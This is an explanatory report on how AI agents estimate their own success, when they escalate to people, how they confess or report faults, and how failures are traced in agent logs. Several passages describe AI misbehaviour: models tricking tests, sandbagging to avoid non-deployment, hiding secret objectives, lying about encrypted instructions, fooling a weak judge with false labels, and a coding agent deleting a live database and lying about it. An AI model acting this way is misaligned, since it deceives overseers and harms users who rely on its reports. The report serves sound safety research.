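Claude's confidence had fallen slightly more on tasks that it went on to solve than on tasks that it failed, so Claude's 17% is weak evidence of healthy caution. An engineer who stopped jobs when confidence dropped would have stopped jobs that were going to succeed as well as jobs that were going to fail.

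Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the estimates either. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly lower after the task than before it (e.g. 0.58 against 0.62 for GPT), although with so few successes the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting that the fix required. After seeing a plausible patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

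Looking for bugs lowered every model's overconfidence but raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. One ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that added a field to a list of data to fetch. The bug-hunting review found that another function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave the patch, which also failed, a 25% chance. For GPT, however, the bug hunt lowered confidence equally on good and bad patches, and applying Platt scaling to the ordinary estimates corrected them far better, reaching a calibration error of 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, but again there is too little evidence to rule out chance.

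In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did no better than the others.

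These coding results are much worse than the AUROC of 0.85 that Li and colleagues found for web research. Even there, no method exceeded 0.60 halfway through a job. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the outcome if the agent is about to abandon that line. Li and colleagues also found that restarting finished jobs with low final confidence worked better than interrupting jobs midway.

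The difference at the end of a job may come from the tasks. An agent that has found an answer on the web can compare it with each clue in the question, while a patch may look right and still fail a test the agent can't see. Another possible explanation is that the research agents were rating their own completed searches, whereas the second agent in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment saw only the patch. Until someone separates these explanations, a company with a coding agent shouldn't count on anything like 0.85.

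Newer models may be better calibrated, but overconfidence hasn't disappeared. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), models predicted their chance of success before starting command-line tasks. On one benchmark, the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B. The gaps were slightly wider on a harder benchmark.

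### Why training can reward confident guessing

Part of the explanation may be how developers score their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. A model trained to do well on such benchmarks will learn to guess. SWE-bench has the same flaw, because a patch either passes the tests or earns nothing.

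Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks. A separate test of honesty would have little influence, they argue, while the leaderboards that developers care about still reward bluffing.

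This explains why models guess when they should abstain, but it explains less well why they state percentages that are too high. A right-or-wrong score ignores the stated percentage, so it rewards neither inflated figures nor accurate ones. Barkan and colleagues found evidence that the percentages themselves are a problem. They offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for solving a programming task and costing $1 for failing. Each model could solve about half of the tasks it saw. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. They found that all the models chose sensibly given their own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high.

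Developers can train the agent's stated percentage directly by rewarding low Brier scores. The expected score is lowest when the agent states the true probability. For example, if a patch has a 70% chance of working, an agent that says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one that says 90% can expect 0.25.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used this reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text simulation of household chores. At each step, the agent stated its chance of completing the chore, and training scored that estimate against the outcome. Variants of the method cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate.

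The trained agent could predict from its first step which chores it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts at the same chore from bad ones. Predicting which tasks will fail would help a company decide which bugs to give to a person, but not which of two patches for the same bug to trust. Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs in three simulated environments. In two of them, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained confidence. The method is promising, but it needs a test on a strong model and real code.

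### When to ask a person

Suppose a careful review costs $60 and a faulty patch that reaches customers costs $2,000. Let e be the chance that a patch is faulty. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is e × $2,000. If someone does, the company pays $60 and, for the moment, one can assume that the review catches every fault. Asking is therefore cheaper when

e × $2,000 > $60, or e > 3%.

In general, the system should ask when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a failure. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule in terms of the chance of success: here, the system should act alone only if the patch is at least 97% likely to work. This is also the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues propose, with the confidence threshold t set to 97% and a penalty of about 32 points for a wrong answer.

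The rule depends on an accurate estimate of e. If the agent estimates 2%, the expected loss appears to be $40, so it skips the $60 review. If the true rate is 20%, the expected loss is $400, and each skipped review costs the company $340 on average, or $34,000 over 100 patches. The reverse mistake costs much less. If the agent estimates 20% when the true rate is 2%, the company spends $60 to avoid an expected loss of $40, which wastes $20.

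A company needs a lot of evidence before it can trust a stated 2% risk of a fault. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, 100 patches with that rating would all have to be free of faults before the company could be 95% confident that the true fault rate was below 3%. None of the coding agents above came close to such accuracy. When failures are this expensive, a company shouldn't yet skip a review because the agent reports high confidence. The estimates are more useful where a failure costs $200 and the threshold is 30%, or for deciding which patches to review for an hour instead of ten minutes.

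*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the rule to cases where the person or system that takes over a job may also get it wrong. At the end of a job, the threshold for asking rises by that person's or system's error rate. If 5% of patches are still faulty after review, the agent should ask only when the chance of a fault is above 8%, rather than 3%.

When models aren't told how sure to be before acting, they use very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act when the rule's accuracy was above about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to act only above about 91%. Either threshold could be right, depending on how much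 worse a wrong action is than passing the case to a person, but the researchers hadn't specified this.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and also let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation, and it made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of prediction it hadn't trained on. But the prompt had supplied the accuracy figure. When the prompt omitted it, the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, which is harder. An ordinary program in the scaffold can do the arithmetic just as well, once it has a corrected estimate from the agent.

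### When the system asks too often

The rule also assumes that $60 pays for a careful reading, which may not be true if the agent asks too often. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of the users in those 80 reports had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

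Review is worth less when reviewers are tired. Suppose 20 of every 100 patches are faulty, and tired reviewers hurry and catch only two of them. The error rate after review is 18%, so the threshold for requesting a review rises to 21%, and even a patch with a 20% chance of failing is no longer worth a $60 review. An unnecessary question therefore takes up the reviewer's time and also makes the next review less reliable.

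Approval records can hide this decline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't treat them as proof that the agent was right. Automatic approval doesn't always mean inattention, though. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than others but interrupted the agent more often too.

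A company can remove many permission prompts by limiting what the agent can damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer. This is safe only if the sandbox's boundaries are correct.

The remaining questions should be ones that a person needs to answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed, made vague or contradicted. Agents can question a simulated person, who answers only questions about these gaps. The score combines the share of gaps that an agent resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant, so that a poor result on either keeps the score low. An agent that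 resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

The agents mostly asked too little. With full information, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it resolved 14% of the gaps and solved 5.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3%. On the coding tasks, Claude resolved about a third of the gaps, and nearly three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant, so an agent can ask many unnecessary questions and still miss information it needs. Making agents ask everything at the start doesn't solve the problem. When Trinh and colleagues showed Claude only the description of a database task, without letting it explore the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%.

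Before asking a person, an agent can also search for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the answer is in the company's records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. After three failures, the next search has only about a 17% chance, because the answer probably isn't in the records. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

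When an agent should ask a person a question depends on more than how uncertain it is. If the agent has other work to do in the meantime, it may be better to ask early, carry on, and withdraw the question if the answer turns up. The best order in which to answer questions depends on all the questions waiting. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a policy that estimated how much each pair of jobs would delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. But they assume the person always answers correctly, which is least likely when the queue is long.

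## Getting the system to report its own faults

An engineer can't tell from a confidence figure what to repair. In the editing-tool case, the engineer knew where to start looking because the agent had also reported that its edits seemed to have no effect.

### What an agent can know about its own faults

An agent might report that its output may be wrong, that it broke an instruction, or that something in its software or training seems faulty. It has different evidence for each, so an engineer shouldn't trust all three reports equally.

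An agent checking its patch for faults can look at the task, the code and the results of any tests it ran, but it usually can't see the tests that will be used to evaluate the patch.

An agent that broke an instruction often has all the evidence it needs to report the fault. If a customer told it to leave a folder alone and the trace shows an edit there, the agent only has to compare the two, and the engineer can check the report the same way. Detecting the fault is harder when the instruction is vague, or when the scaffold has dropped the early part of a long trace to save space.

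The agent gets information about its software only through the scaffold. If it relied on the editing tool's false "success" message, it would mistakenly report that the job was finished. It could detect the fault only by rereading the file.

Faults that come from training are the hardest for an agent to report, because it has no record of its training data and can't read its own weights. It may notice a pattern in its behaviour, repeat something it learned about itself during training, or perhaps detect something about its internal state. Researchers disagree about how much of this detection is real.

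### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

Training can teach a model to hide the shortcuts it takes if admitting them lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

The model first answers the user as usual. It then receives a message asking for a *confession*, a separate report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every stated or implied instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any ambiguities and difficult judgements. A second model, the judge, scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. The judge doesn't need to be told whether the model really broke a rule.

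The main answer has its own reward, for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and the confession doesn't affect it. Suppose a model gets 10 points by tricking the tests for a piece of code. If it lost those points by confessing, it would score higher by staying silent. If a confession added to the reward for the code, the model could score higher by cheating and confessing than by doing the work. OpenAI avoids both problems by applying the confession reward only to the confession. However, the model still gets the 10 points for cheating, so the method exposes cheating without discouraging it.

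A company can accidentally bring back the incentive to underreport faults if it tries two versions of a prompt and keeps the one whose runs produce fewer fault reports. With that version, the system may have just as many faults and report fewer of them.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length. In its confession, it reported following the instruction about the letter's subject but not the one about sentence length, and noted that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

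OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, broken instructions and made-up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would therefore have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half the cases, or 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The share of bad runs that went unreported would be more useful for comparing reporting methods.

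False confessions seem to have been less of a problem. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up analysis of a newer training run. Even before training, when the model had behaved well, it mostly either said so in its confessions or didn't mention the bad behaviour. Training made more difference when the model had behaved badly. After training, the model was more likely to admit that it had failed an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

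Results on one test appeared to get worse. The prompt warned the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In many of the failures, the trained model's confession included the wrong answers but left out the attempt to stay below the limit. An engineer who received such a confession would know the answers were wrong but might look for the wrong cause.

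OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. The company used relatively little data and computation, and the confessions are still imperfect.

### Telling the truth and fooling the judge

A sceptic could object that a confession is just another output, trained to satisfy another judge, and may be only a plausible story. People also invent explanations for their own behaviour. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that people sometimes fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the outcome of a choice they made.

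*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model's self-report that was probably such a story. Researchers asked a model to judge its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its next words. It usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as accurately, so the first model was apparently judging its own writing as an outside reader would.

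Barak and colleagues reply that the judge doesn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as telling the truth is the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then pays better. After it cheats, a false denial might also have a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge. But the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests, and the judge can easily check that. If the judge accepts such a confession 90% of the time, honesty pays better. In general, the model should confess when

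h > f,

where h is the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and f is the chance that it accepts a false one.

OpenAI tested this in the word-count task by using a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it with false labels, so the judge caught fewer bad answers as training went on. But the confessions improved under the same judge, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

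That is encouraging, but a miscounted sentence is among the easiest faults to admit. An agent may suspect that its patch will fail when two jobs edit a file at once, but be unable to produce an example. A judge might then find "no known problems" more convincing than a vague worry, which would make f larger than h.

A confession can also satisfy the judge while omitting an important problem. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer honestly about the listed instructions but never mention a problem nobody asked about. The model's written reasoning may reveal such problems if the company can read it. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, though some of those tests measured what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had broken a rule. Anthropic describes a similar weakness in lie detectors.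 They score only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

The argument also fails when the system doesn't know about the fault. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Rewarding honesty can't make an agent report that a tool returned a false "success" if the agent believed it.

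### What training for honesty improves

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level question and then truthfully reported whether its answer was right, which it was half of the time. They tested it on four long tasks, each with a secret objective that the instructions told it not to reveal. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors and secretly use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.

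When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of runs without one. Training raised the model's F1 score, which combines the share of secrets it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, from 0 to 0.98. Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But the model still carried out the secret objectives as often as before.

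In one variation, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, so it never learned to produce the wrong answers itself. On two of the tasks, it then admitted far fewer secret objectives, and it revealed no details on any of them. This is probably because the model already admitted errors of this kind, so the training had little dishonesty to correct.

In the other variation, Li and colleagues used expert questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed. When they trained it to call them true instead, much of the benefit came back. The method seems to teach a model to report what it believes, but it doesn't help the model find errors in those beliefs.

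The model had to disobey an instruction to confess, so some of what looks like honesty may be disobedience. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the trained model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the result. The secrets were also written in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would reveal an objective that a model acquired during training.

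At Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tested harder cases in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), using five settings in which Claude models lied. In one, they had trained a model to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them. Training on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. When they asked the models to classify their own statements as true or false, the AUROC was 0.82 without any special training and 0.88 with the best method. Asking a model about its earlier answer in a separate conversation is therefore a useful check that needs no special training.

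They also tried to train an "honest-only" mode, which, like OpenAI's confession, gives the model a separate place to tell the truth. It did no better than training the model to be honest in general. The models sometimes lied in the honest mode too, and training that mode also made the ordinary one more honest, so the two weren't really separate.

This makes OpenAI's result harder to interpret. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before the extra training, and there is little sign that it was deliberately hiding anything. The training may have made it more thorough rather than more honest. Either would be useful to an engineer, but only greater honesty would help with a model that deliberately hides something. The weak-judge experiment is better evidence, since the model learned to cheat during training, but it had no comparison run that used the same training without rewards for confessing.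 A more decisive experiment would start with a model that lies in its confessions. It would also ask the model the same questions as an ordinary follow-up, to test whether the separate confession makes a difference.

Experiments on lying models have another weakness. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that models trained to lie for such experiments often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. A model that has simply learned a wrong answer isn't lying when it repeats it, so it has no lie to confess.

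### Can a model detect its own internal state?

If models could detect their own internal faults, they might report problems that don't appear in the trace. Researchers test this ability by making a known change to a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded Claude's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words. He added the difference to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation, told Claude that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

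A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best injection strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether injections simply make a model say yes, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

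In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models detected that something was wrong far more often than they identified what it was. Nearly three-quarters of Qwen's specific wrong guesses were "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) located detection and identification in largely different parts of a smaller model, Gemma3-27B. Suppressing the internal pattern linked to refusing requests made that model detect many more injections, perhaps because it had learned in training to deny having thoughts.

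| Experiment | Noticed an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | Up to 54% | Up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 32% | Up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
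| The same model with refusals suppressed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The figures depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights detected only 0.3% of injections by default. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. An engineer who asks an agent whether anything seems wrong could therefore get very different answers from slightly different prompts.

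The controls also leave some doubt. Under injection, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, at one of the settings where it did best. It claimed to notice an injected thought more often than that, so a habit of saying yes doesn't fully explain the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that earlier experiments compared injections with random disturbances of the same size, which may do less damage than the injections. The models might be noticing a disruption to their processing without having any special access to their thoughts.

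Even that could be useful for maintenance, since an alarm doesn't have to identify the cause. But Claude had been told that someone might have injected a thought, and a real fault wouldn't come with that explanation. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that models sometimes have access to information about themselves that an outside observer lacks, but not universally or reliably.

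Reports about training faults have the same weakness. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on models with deliberately implanted habits. Engineers can add these weights to another model to make it describe habits it picked up in training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried the method on eight versions of one model, seven of which each had a different hidden behaviour. Reporting rates ranged from 100% on some versions to 0% on others. A company that found no fault this way couldn't tell whether the model was sound or the method had failed.

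A model may also act on something it has learned long before it can describe it. In the training runs in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate self-reports appeared long after good decisions did, and quite suddenly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model that describes its training correctly may be recalling a stored fact about itself instead of observing how it decides. That fact could become outdated if later training changes the model's behaviour but not the description. When a model reports that something in its training seems faulty, engineers should run tests on it and not retrain it based on the report alone.

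### Unfinished work and false alarms

An agent makes a self-report whenever it tells a user that a job is done. Li and colleagues cite news reports that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then lied about it. A developer can test for this kind of dishonesty by giving an agent jobs it can't finish, such as ones that need a disabled tool, and comparing its final message with the trace.

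The rate of false success claims depends on which jobs the developer counts. If an agent fails 50 of 1,000 jobs and claims to have finished ten of those, it made a false claim in 1% of all jobs but in 20% of the failures. The developer also has to count finished jobs that the agent reports as unfinished, or an agent could score perfectly by never claiming success. A program in the scaffold can check some claims without relying on the agent's honesty, such as whether the agent ran the tests it says passed.

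Even a good reporting system can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 runs contain a serious fault, and the agent reports 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would then raise 36 true alarms and 48 false ones.

| | Agent reports a fault | Agent reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Sound runs | 48 | 912 | 960 |
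| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The reports are useful even though more than half of them are false. At $60 a review, reviewing the 84 flagged runs costs $5,040, while reviewing all 1,000 would cost $60,000. If a fault costs $2,000, a review is worth its cost only when the chance of a fault is at least 3%. About 0.4% of the unflagged runs are faulty, so reviewing them would cost more than it saves.

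As the system improves, a smaller share of its fault reports will be true. If only 4 runs in 1,000 are faulty and the agent reports faults as accurately as before, it will produce about 50 false alarms for every 3 or 4 true reports. Reviewers may then stop reading them. Automatically trying to reproduce each reported fault would help. In the original example, if this check confirmed 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 29 true reports and 5 false ones, but the process would miss 11 faults instead of 4.

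A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. When Wang and colleagues had models check for lies in replies to ordinary requests, most of the checks flagged about 5% of the replies. But some of the flagged replies contained errors, so a person has to read a sample before counting every flag as false.

The 90% figure is harder to establish, because nobody sees the faults the agent misses. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen runs from the 916 unflagged ones would have about a 37% chance of finding at least one of the four faulty runs. A better method is to plant known faults, such as a tool that returns "success" without doing anything, and count how many the agent reports. Planted faults may be easier to notice than real ones, so the resulting figure is probably too high.

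### What a usable fault report contains

A good fault report separates what the agent observed from its explanation. The engineer can check "the file was unchanged when I reread it" in the trace, while "the editing tool is broken" is a guess. If the report gives only the guess, she may start repairing the wrong part.

The scaffold should fill in facts it already has, such as the version of each tool, because the agent may get them wrong. It should also store the report where the agent can't edit or delete it. The agent has to supply the rest, including what it didn't check, so that the engineer doesn't mistake silence for a clean result. For the editing tool, the first report might have looked like this:

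| Part of the report | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Job and versions | Job number, time, and versions of the model, prompt and editing tool | Scaffold |
| What happened | Three edits returned "success", but the file was unchanged when reread | Agent |
| What should have happened | The new passage should have replaced the old one, or the tool should have returned an error | Agent |
| Evidence | Links to the three edits and the later reading of the file | Agent, with links that the scaffold checks |
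| How to reproduce it | Make any edit to this file with the tool, then read the file again | Agent |
| Suspected cause | 70% that the editing tool is at fault; otherwise the file may be write-protected | Agent |
| Possible damage | Earlier jobs for this customer may be marked as finished when they aren't | Agent |
| Not checked | Other customers' files, and other tools that change files | Agent |

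## Tracing a failure to its cause and drafting a fix

The engineer now has a symptom and a guess about its cause, which she has to check before the agent drafts a fix. The step where a job visibly fails is often a poor place to start looking.

### Where a failure starts and where it shows

An ordinary program usually stops with an error message at the line that went wrong, but an agent can keep working for dozens of steps after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can also fail silently and return a wrong result.

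*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates five points in the course of a fault, which are far apart in the editing-tool case. The fault originates in the tool's code, written long before the job. It becomes active when the agent edits a file with two-character line endings. The first visible deviation is that the file hasn't changed, which the agent notices only if it rereads the file. The symptom appears perhaps thirty steps later, when the customer's tests still fail. The job then ends with the bug still in the customer's program. An engineer who started from the failing tests might blame the model for writing a bad fix, although the fix was never written to the file.

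A model's own mistakes can also show up several steps after they are made. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films shared by two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another misread it, leaving out the tenth film and counting the eleventh instead. As a result, the team answered five at step 19, when the right answer was six.

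Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call such a cause the *decisive error*. Let Z be 1 if a job fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the trace τ, replace the action at step t with a correct one, let the later steps follow from it, and call the result τₜ. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Correcting step 19 would also have given the right number of films, but step 16 came first. *AgentRx* (2026) similarly chooses the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover.

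Both rules identify a step in the trace, but that step isn't always what needs repair. The agent did nothing wrong when it called the editing tool. Even if the engineer finds the step where the tool returned its false "success", she still has to find the faulty line in the tool's code.

### How often models find the right step

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed traces from 127 multi-agent systems into a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive errors, or 27 minutes per trace, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best method the researchers tried in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

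Scores have risen a lot since then. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave plain prompts to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Deng and colleagues tested a more elaborate method on Who&When and Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers deliberately inserted the errors.

| Traces | What looked for the error | Exact step found |
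|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short (9 steps on average) | Five recent models, plain prompt | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long (29 steps on average) | The same five models | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all 184 | GLM-5.2, reading the whole trace at once | 17.9% |
| Who&When, all 184 | GLM-5.2 with Deng and colleagues' method | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text traces | GLM-5.2, reading the whole trace at once | 69.7% |
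| Who&When Pro, 300 text traces | GLM-5.2 with Deng and colleagues' method | 80.3% |

The long-trace percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 traces. If so, the best and worst of the five models differ by four traces, which is too few to justify choosing one over another.

Deng and colleagues' method first links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It then marks steps that may have broken a requirement of the task and traces where each suspicious piece of information came from and went. Finally, a model judges whether a correct action was possible at each suspect step and would have made the job succeed. These conditions define a decisive error, but the model judges them from the trace, without rerunning anything.

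The method's advantage shrinks if the engineer also reads the steps around the suggested one. When suggestions within three steps of the correct one counted as successes, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 71.7% of the Who&When traces with the method and 68.5% without it. The gap is small partly because many of the traces have ten steps or fewer, so a seven-step window covers most of each one. On a trace with hundreds of steps, pinpointing the step would save more reading.

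The higher scores on Who&When Pro are probably less informative about real failures, because an error that researchers insert into a run may stand out more than one that came from the agent's own misunderstanding. Even on this benchmark, the best method classified the type of error correctly only 41% of the time. An engineer needs an explanation of the error as well as the number of the step where it occurred. *TrajAudit* (2026), which tests diagnosis on coding agents, scores the two separately.

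A simple program can match a language model at finding the step where a long trace went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a program that looks for error messages, retries, repetition and drift away from the task. It found the right step in 17.2% of the long Who&When traces, the same as a GPT-4o judge. Always choosing the last step scored 12.1%. On the short traces, the judge did much better, with 30.2% against the program's 12.7%. A vendor that reports a score on long traces should therefore also report such a program's score.

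Some models also seem to have information about the error that they don't use in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the best prompt found the error in 14% of the short traces, and a classifier found it in 48%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations only partly separate faulty steps from the rest, which is consistent with the classifier missing about half the errors. Most companies can't use this method on commercial models, because the providers don't reveal the activations.

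### Errors that benchmarks count differently

*TRAIL* (2025) introduced a benchmark for finding every error in a trace. The benchmark contains 841 labelled errors in 148 traces of agents answering research questions or fixing software.

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested a product made by their employer, Deepchecks, on these traces. The product evaluates each step separately and then the agent's behaviour as a whole. Using GPT-5.4, it scored 0.82 on the research traces and 0.86 on the software traces. The same model scored 0.29 and 0.07 when it had to process each trace in one pass, and nearly a quarter of the software traces were too long for it to process.

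Splitting up the work probably helps, but the score measures only the share of reported errors that were in labelled places, so it doesn't penalise missed errors. A tool that reported one error per trace, always in a labelled place, would score a perfect 1.0 while finding only 148 of the 841 errors, or about 18%. Buyers of such a tool need to know both this score and the share of all errors that the tool finds.

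One trace shows why the product checks both single steps and the whole job. An agent had to find measurements in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. Both kinds of check caught the made-up measurements. The step checks also caught some badly formed tool calls that the whole-job checks missed. Only the whole-job checks caught that the agent searched poorly and kept repeating failed actions.

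The labels in TRAIL also contain errors. In one trace, an agent kept sending badly formed instructions to a page-scrolling tool, and the annotators sometimes blamed the tool's step and sometimes the model's. An engineer who trusted the labels would respond to the same fault by repairing the tool in some cases and the prompt in others.

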